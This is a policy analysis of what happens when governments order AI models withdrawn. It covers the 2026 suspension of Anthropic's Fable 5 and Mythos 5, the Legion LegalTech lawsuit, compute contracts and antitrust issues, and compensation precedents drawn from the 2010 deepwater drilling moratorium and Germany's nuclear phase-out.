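On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of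 what makes models capable.

A company that held back a model under such an agreement would be pausing voluntarily. Most customers would have no claim, because the standard terms don't promise access to unreleased models. A customer that had negotiated a release date or access to each new model might have one. To be excused, the developer would have to show that the agreement was beyond its control, even though it had chosen to sign it.

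Competitors that agree to limit what they sell also risk breaking US antitrust law, and safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

The Defense Production Act already gives broad protection to companies that obey orders, and it could solve both problems. Under section 708, the government can approve a voluntary agreement among competitors for national defence. A company that acts under the agreement has a defence to antitrust claims. It also has a defence to breach of contract claims if the main cause of the breach was something it did during an emergency to carry out the agreement, though it must still limit the other side's losses. With that approval, a developer that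 paused under OpenAI's proposal would be in nearly the same position as one that had received an order.

### Computing capacity that developers must pay for anyway

Developers rent much of their computing capacity under long contracts. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft. The companies have not published the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell what would happen to the commitment in a shutdown.

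If the commitment is take-or-pay, the developer must keep paying for computing capacity it cannot use during a shutdown. Suppose a developer owes $10 million a day for capacity, and the withdrawn model was using 30% of it. If the developer cannot use those chips for anything else, it wastes $3 million a day, or $57 million in a 19-day shutdown and about $550 million in a six-month one. It could use some of the chips to serve other models or run research, as long as the order allowed that.

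Quinn Emanuel advises parties to state in the contract whether a force majeure event excuses minimum capacity commitments. If they don't, the developer is probably in the same position as the solar-panel maker Kyocera. Kyocera had promised to buy material from Hemlock Semiconductor and blamed a US-China trade war when the business became unprofitable. A Michigan appeals court rejected its force majeure defence in 2015 because the problem was a fall in prices, and Kyocera could have negotiated a clause that covered government manipulation of the market. An order against a model would similarly make the developer's chips less valuable, but the developer could still pay for them.

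These commitments make any long stop more expensive, whether a government orders it or the developer chooses it. They should therefore make developers more hostile to industry-wide pauses on new models, because no other use could fill that much capacity. This is an inference from the structure of the contracts, and no developer has admitted it. If a government instead ordered a data centre to close, the owner could no longer supply the capacity, so the developer would probably owe nothing for it. The loss would then fall on the owner, who would have the stronger reason to fight the order.

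### Deployers: the Legion suit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It used Anthropic's models, and its software team included Canadians working from Canada. Lutnick's letter of 12 June therefore covered some of Legion's staff, who would have lost access to Fable 5 even if Anthropic had found a way to check nationality.

On 23 June Legion sued the federal government in Washington, D.C. It asked the court to set aside the directive and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that a company could not win back competitive ground lost during a suspension. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to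 undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed "a contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and argued that the directive went beyond the export control statute, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act.

Legion, the customer, went to court but did not sue Anthropic, the developer that had received the order. Anthropic was negotiating while the case was pending. When The Next Web asked it for comment, it pointed to a statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter.

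The contracts would lead one to expect this choice, though nobody outside Legion knows how much they influenced it. Under Anthropic's standard terms, a claim against the developer would have been close to hopeless. The same terms weaken Legion's argument about a contractual right, since Anthropic could have ended the contract on 30 days' notice.

If Anthropic had owed Legion a fixed sum for each day of the outage, Legion would have had less reason to sue and a weaker case for an injunction. Judges normally grant a preliminary injunction only if the plaintiff would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. Legion could still have claimed that it might not survive, but the government could have used the guaranteed compensation to argue that the loss was an ordinary financial one.

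No court reached these questions because Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the suit once access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

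One suit is weak evidence about deployers in general. Some will leave a supplier instead of challenging its government. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* describes buyers' anxiety that a model can disappear overnight and suggests that companies must now consider which country a model comes from. End customers are less likely than deployers to sue, because each one usually loses little and many do not know which model their software uses.

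### Anthropic went to court over a different order

Anthropic did sue over the Pentagon's restrictions, although those restrictions left it free to supply Claude. Its contract terms probably explain little of the difference between its two responses, because the terms protected it from customers' claims in both disputes.

The Pentagon's measures were open-ended, followed a public quarrel over Anthropic's own policies and drove customers away. In June, by contrast, the company faced a specific complaint about a safeguard, which it could fix. A developer that is protected from damages can still lose a great deal of future business, and it will fight an order that threatens that business.

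### The deepwater drilling moratorium of 2010

The closest precedent for a safety shutdown that disrupts a long chain of contracts is the halt to deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a rig that BP had hired from Transocean, killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered a six-month stop to new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. The order halted work on 33 wells, most of which had no connection to BP.

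Oil companies rent such rigs by the day, and BP had been paying about $500,000 a day for the *Deepwater Horizon*. At that rate, six idle months would cost about $90 million per rig. The order barred oil companies from drilling but did not prevent them from paying rent, so rig owners and their customers quickly disagreed about who should bear the cost.

Anadarko, an oil company, declared force majeure in June and ended its contract for the *Noble Amos Runner*, a rig owned by Noble. Noble denied that the moratorium justified this, and the two companies went to court in Texas. As the buyer, Anadarko would have done badly under many of the pandemic leases, whose force majeure clauses did not excuse payment. It also owned a quarter of the well that had blown out, so it may have been less free of fault than another oil company, although BP ran the operation.

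Under a different arrangement, Noble let Shell suspend its contracts and pay a reduced rate while the restrictions lasted, with the lost time added to the end of the contracts. Both companies had reason to stay on good terms because they were agreeing to other long contracts at the same time. The arrangement spread the loss without a lawsuit. A contract for AI capacity could similarly reduce the daily charge during a shutdown order and extend the term.

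Hornbeck Offshore Services, which successfully sued the government over the moratorium, was not itself subject to it. Hornbeck ran supply boats to the rigs and, like Legion, lost business because an order had stopped somebody else. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman, in New Orleans, suspended the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010). He thought the department had not explained why the failure of one rig justified stopping all of them. The department had also implied that outside engineers supported the blanket moratorium, but several of them said they did not.

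Salazar withdrew the first order and issued a new one on 12 July. The new order was based on the type of rig and its safety equipment instead of water depth, but it stopped mostly the same wells. He lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early. Companies still had to meet new safety rules, and the department did not approve a new deepwater well of the kind it had halted until 28 February 2011. Some owners had moved rigs elsewhere by then, including Diamond Offshore, which sent one from the Gulf to Egypt.

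Feldman held the department in contempt for imposing the second moratorium, but a federal appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his injunction had not barred a new order.

Hornbeck won in 25 days, but the wells did not reopen any sooner. This limits what a deployer could expect from a suit like Legion's, because a regulator can replace an order that a judge finds poorly reasoned with a better one. An oil company that had ended a rig contract in early June would have had to explain its decision after the judge suspended the order it relied on. A developer or deployer could face the same problem, although the rules on good-faith compliance with an invalid order would help if it had needed to act before the ruling.

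The comparison has limits. A well that stays closed for six months still holds its oil, whereas a model may be out of date by then. A software company can also switch models much faster than a rig can cross an ocean. But in both 2010 and 2026, a company that had received no direct order and had no contractual right to compensation quickly sued the government.

### Regulators: the cost of an order and the use of fallbacks

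An order becomes more disruptive as more firms come to depend on a model. The June order probably caused as little disruption as an order against a leading model can, because it came three days after release, and it still lasted only 19 days. It also cut off users the government had reason to protect. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, was evaluating the two models when it lost access, according to The Next Web. An official who restricts a model that banks and hospitals already use should expect to grant many more exemptions than Lutnick did in June, and the best-connected firms will probably get theirs first.

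If most deployers could switch to a fallback within two days, shutdown orders would cause smaller losses. A regulator would then have less reason to tolerate a dangerous model, and fewer companies would have a loss worth suing over. The precaution example left out this benefit of spending on fallbacks. However, a government may order shutdowns too often if they cause little loss.

A fallback that can do everything the banned model could may defeat the order's purpose. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 could, anyone who wanted to misuse that ability could have switched models as easily as a law firm could. If officials were right that no other model matched Mythos, the order removed a real danger but left the deployers that most needed the model's full ability without an adequate substitute.

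The conflict is less severe when customers do not need the ability that worries the government. A lawyer who reviews contracts does not need a model that can break into computers. If a substitute reviews contracts well but is poor at hacking, the order achieves its purpose and the lawyer loses little. The restored Fable 5 works roughly like this, since it sends blocked requests to an older model and handles the rest itself. A security company that uses hacking skills to defend its clients has no such substitute.

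Regulators can take this into account when they write an order. Salazar's second moratorium at least tied the restriction to equipment that might fail rather than to water depth. An AI order could similarly name a capability and allow the model to return once the developer has blocked it. Such an order gives the developer something to fix, the deployer some basis for estimating how long the outage will last, and a court a stated reason to review.

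A regulator also needs to know whether the substitutes could handle the extra demand. If a government banned the most popular model, that model's customers would all turn to the same few rivals on the same day, and those rivals might not have enough computing capacity. This problem did not arise in June because customers had barely moved to Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig told clients to keep records of when they lost access and which substitute they used. A regulator that collected such records from enough firms would learn more about the cost of the next order than it would by surveying firms about their intentions.

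### Government compensation

A government could reduce resistance by paying for the losses its orders cause, but American law rarely requires it to pay a company that has lost a supplier. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel cheaply from a company whose entire output the government then requisitioned for the First World War. The Supreme Court refused to compensate Omnia because the government had taken the steel, not Omnia's contract. A deployer that loses its model to a shutdown order has an even weaker claim, since the government has usually taken nothing for its own use.

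*The Taking of Land: When Should Compensation Be Paid?* (1984), by Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro, analyzes the economics of compensating owners when a government may take land on which they are deciding whether to build. An owner who will receive the full value of the building will ignore the chance of a taking and build too much.

Suppose a deployer can spend $80 million to build an AI system that will be worth $100 million, but there is a 30% chance that a ban will make it worthless. The system is worth $70 million on average, so building it wastes $10 million on average. With full compensation, the deployer builds it anyway, because it receives $100 million whether or not the ban happens and makes a $20 million profit. Taxpayers pay $30 million on average. Without compensation, the deployer does not build the system.

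The economists found that compensation does not distort the owner's decision if the amount does not depend on what the owner spends. A fixed payment has the same advantage between a developer and its deployers. They also considered a government that ignores private losses unless it has to pay for them. Compensation would make that government consider those losses before issuing an order, but a safety regulator with a small budget might then leave a dangerous model on sale because it could not afford to ban it.

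Germany's experience with nuclear power shows why a government may pay anyway. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down for three months, and parliament then set closing dates for all the country's reactors. RWE, E.ON and Vattenfall, which owned most of the reactors, sued. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but required compensation for some lost electricity production and for some investments the owners made after the government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010 and before it reversed that decision.

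That second category partly addresses the economists' objection. The owners had invested because the government had told them the reactors could keep running, and the payment did not cover money they spent after the warning. A similar rule for AI could compensate a deployer for what it spent adapting to a model that a regulator had approved, but not for what it spent after the regulator announced an investigation.

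In March 2021 Germany agreed to pay the four reactor owners about €2.4 billion, of which €1.4 billion went to Vattenfall and €880 million to RWE. In return, the owners dropped their remaining cases, including an international arbitration in which Vattenfall had sought more than €4 billion. The settlement came ten years after the shutdown, so it did little to reduce initial resistance.

In 2016, a court in Hanover rejected E.ON's separate claim over the three-month shutdown, partly because E.ON could have challenged the order at once and had not. Such a ruling gives companies a reason to go to court immediately to protect their right to payment, even if they would rather negotiate. An AI compensation scheme should therefore let a developer comply and negotiate without losing its claim.

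Who receives the money matters as much as the amount. If a government paid only Anthropic for a shutdown, Legion would still have had reason to sue, because the standard terms don't oblige Anthropic to share the payment. Paying deployers directly would compensate the firms likely to sue, but covering all their losses would remove their reason to build fallbacks. A modest fixed sum for each week without the model, paid only to firms that had tested a substitute, would avoid most of that problem.

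The company whose conduct led to the order could also pay. In June 2010, BP put $100 million into a fund for rig workers who had lost work because of the moratorium, in addition to the $20 billion it set aside for other claims. Making the company pay is easier to justify when it caused an accident than when officials feared one, as with Fable 5. A developer that must pay everyone affected by an order also has a strong reason to fight it.

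### Anthropic's support for a power to block models

Anthropic objected to the June order, though it supported a statutory power to block unsafe deployments. eWeek's writer found this somewhat ironic but thought Anthropic was right to complain about the missing process.

A sceptic could say that the position costs Anthropic little. An order under a clear statute would fit its suspension clause better than Lutnick's letter did and would leave its customers with the loss, and a statute would also bind its competitors. Both points are inferences about motive, and the first is weaker because Anthropic supports a power to block models before release. At that stage no deployer has built on the model and no end customer has paid for it, so the developer bears almost the whole loss, including the cost of training the model and any computing capacity it had reserved to serve it.

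A government that blocks models before release would therefore meet less resistance from deployers and more from developers. It would also avoid most of the contract disputes that follow when a model becomes unavailable after customers have started to rely on it. The terms on which Fable 5 returned already move toward review before release. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government, and the Commerce Department's AI laboratory tested the new safety filter. If officials ask for a delay during that coordination without issuing a binding order, a developer that agrees is pausing voluntarily, so it should not promise customers a release date before the review ends.
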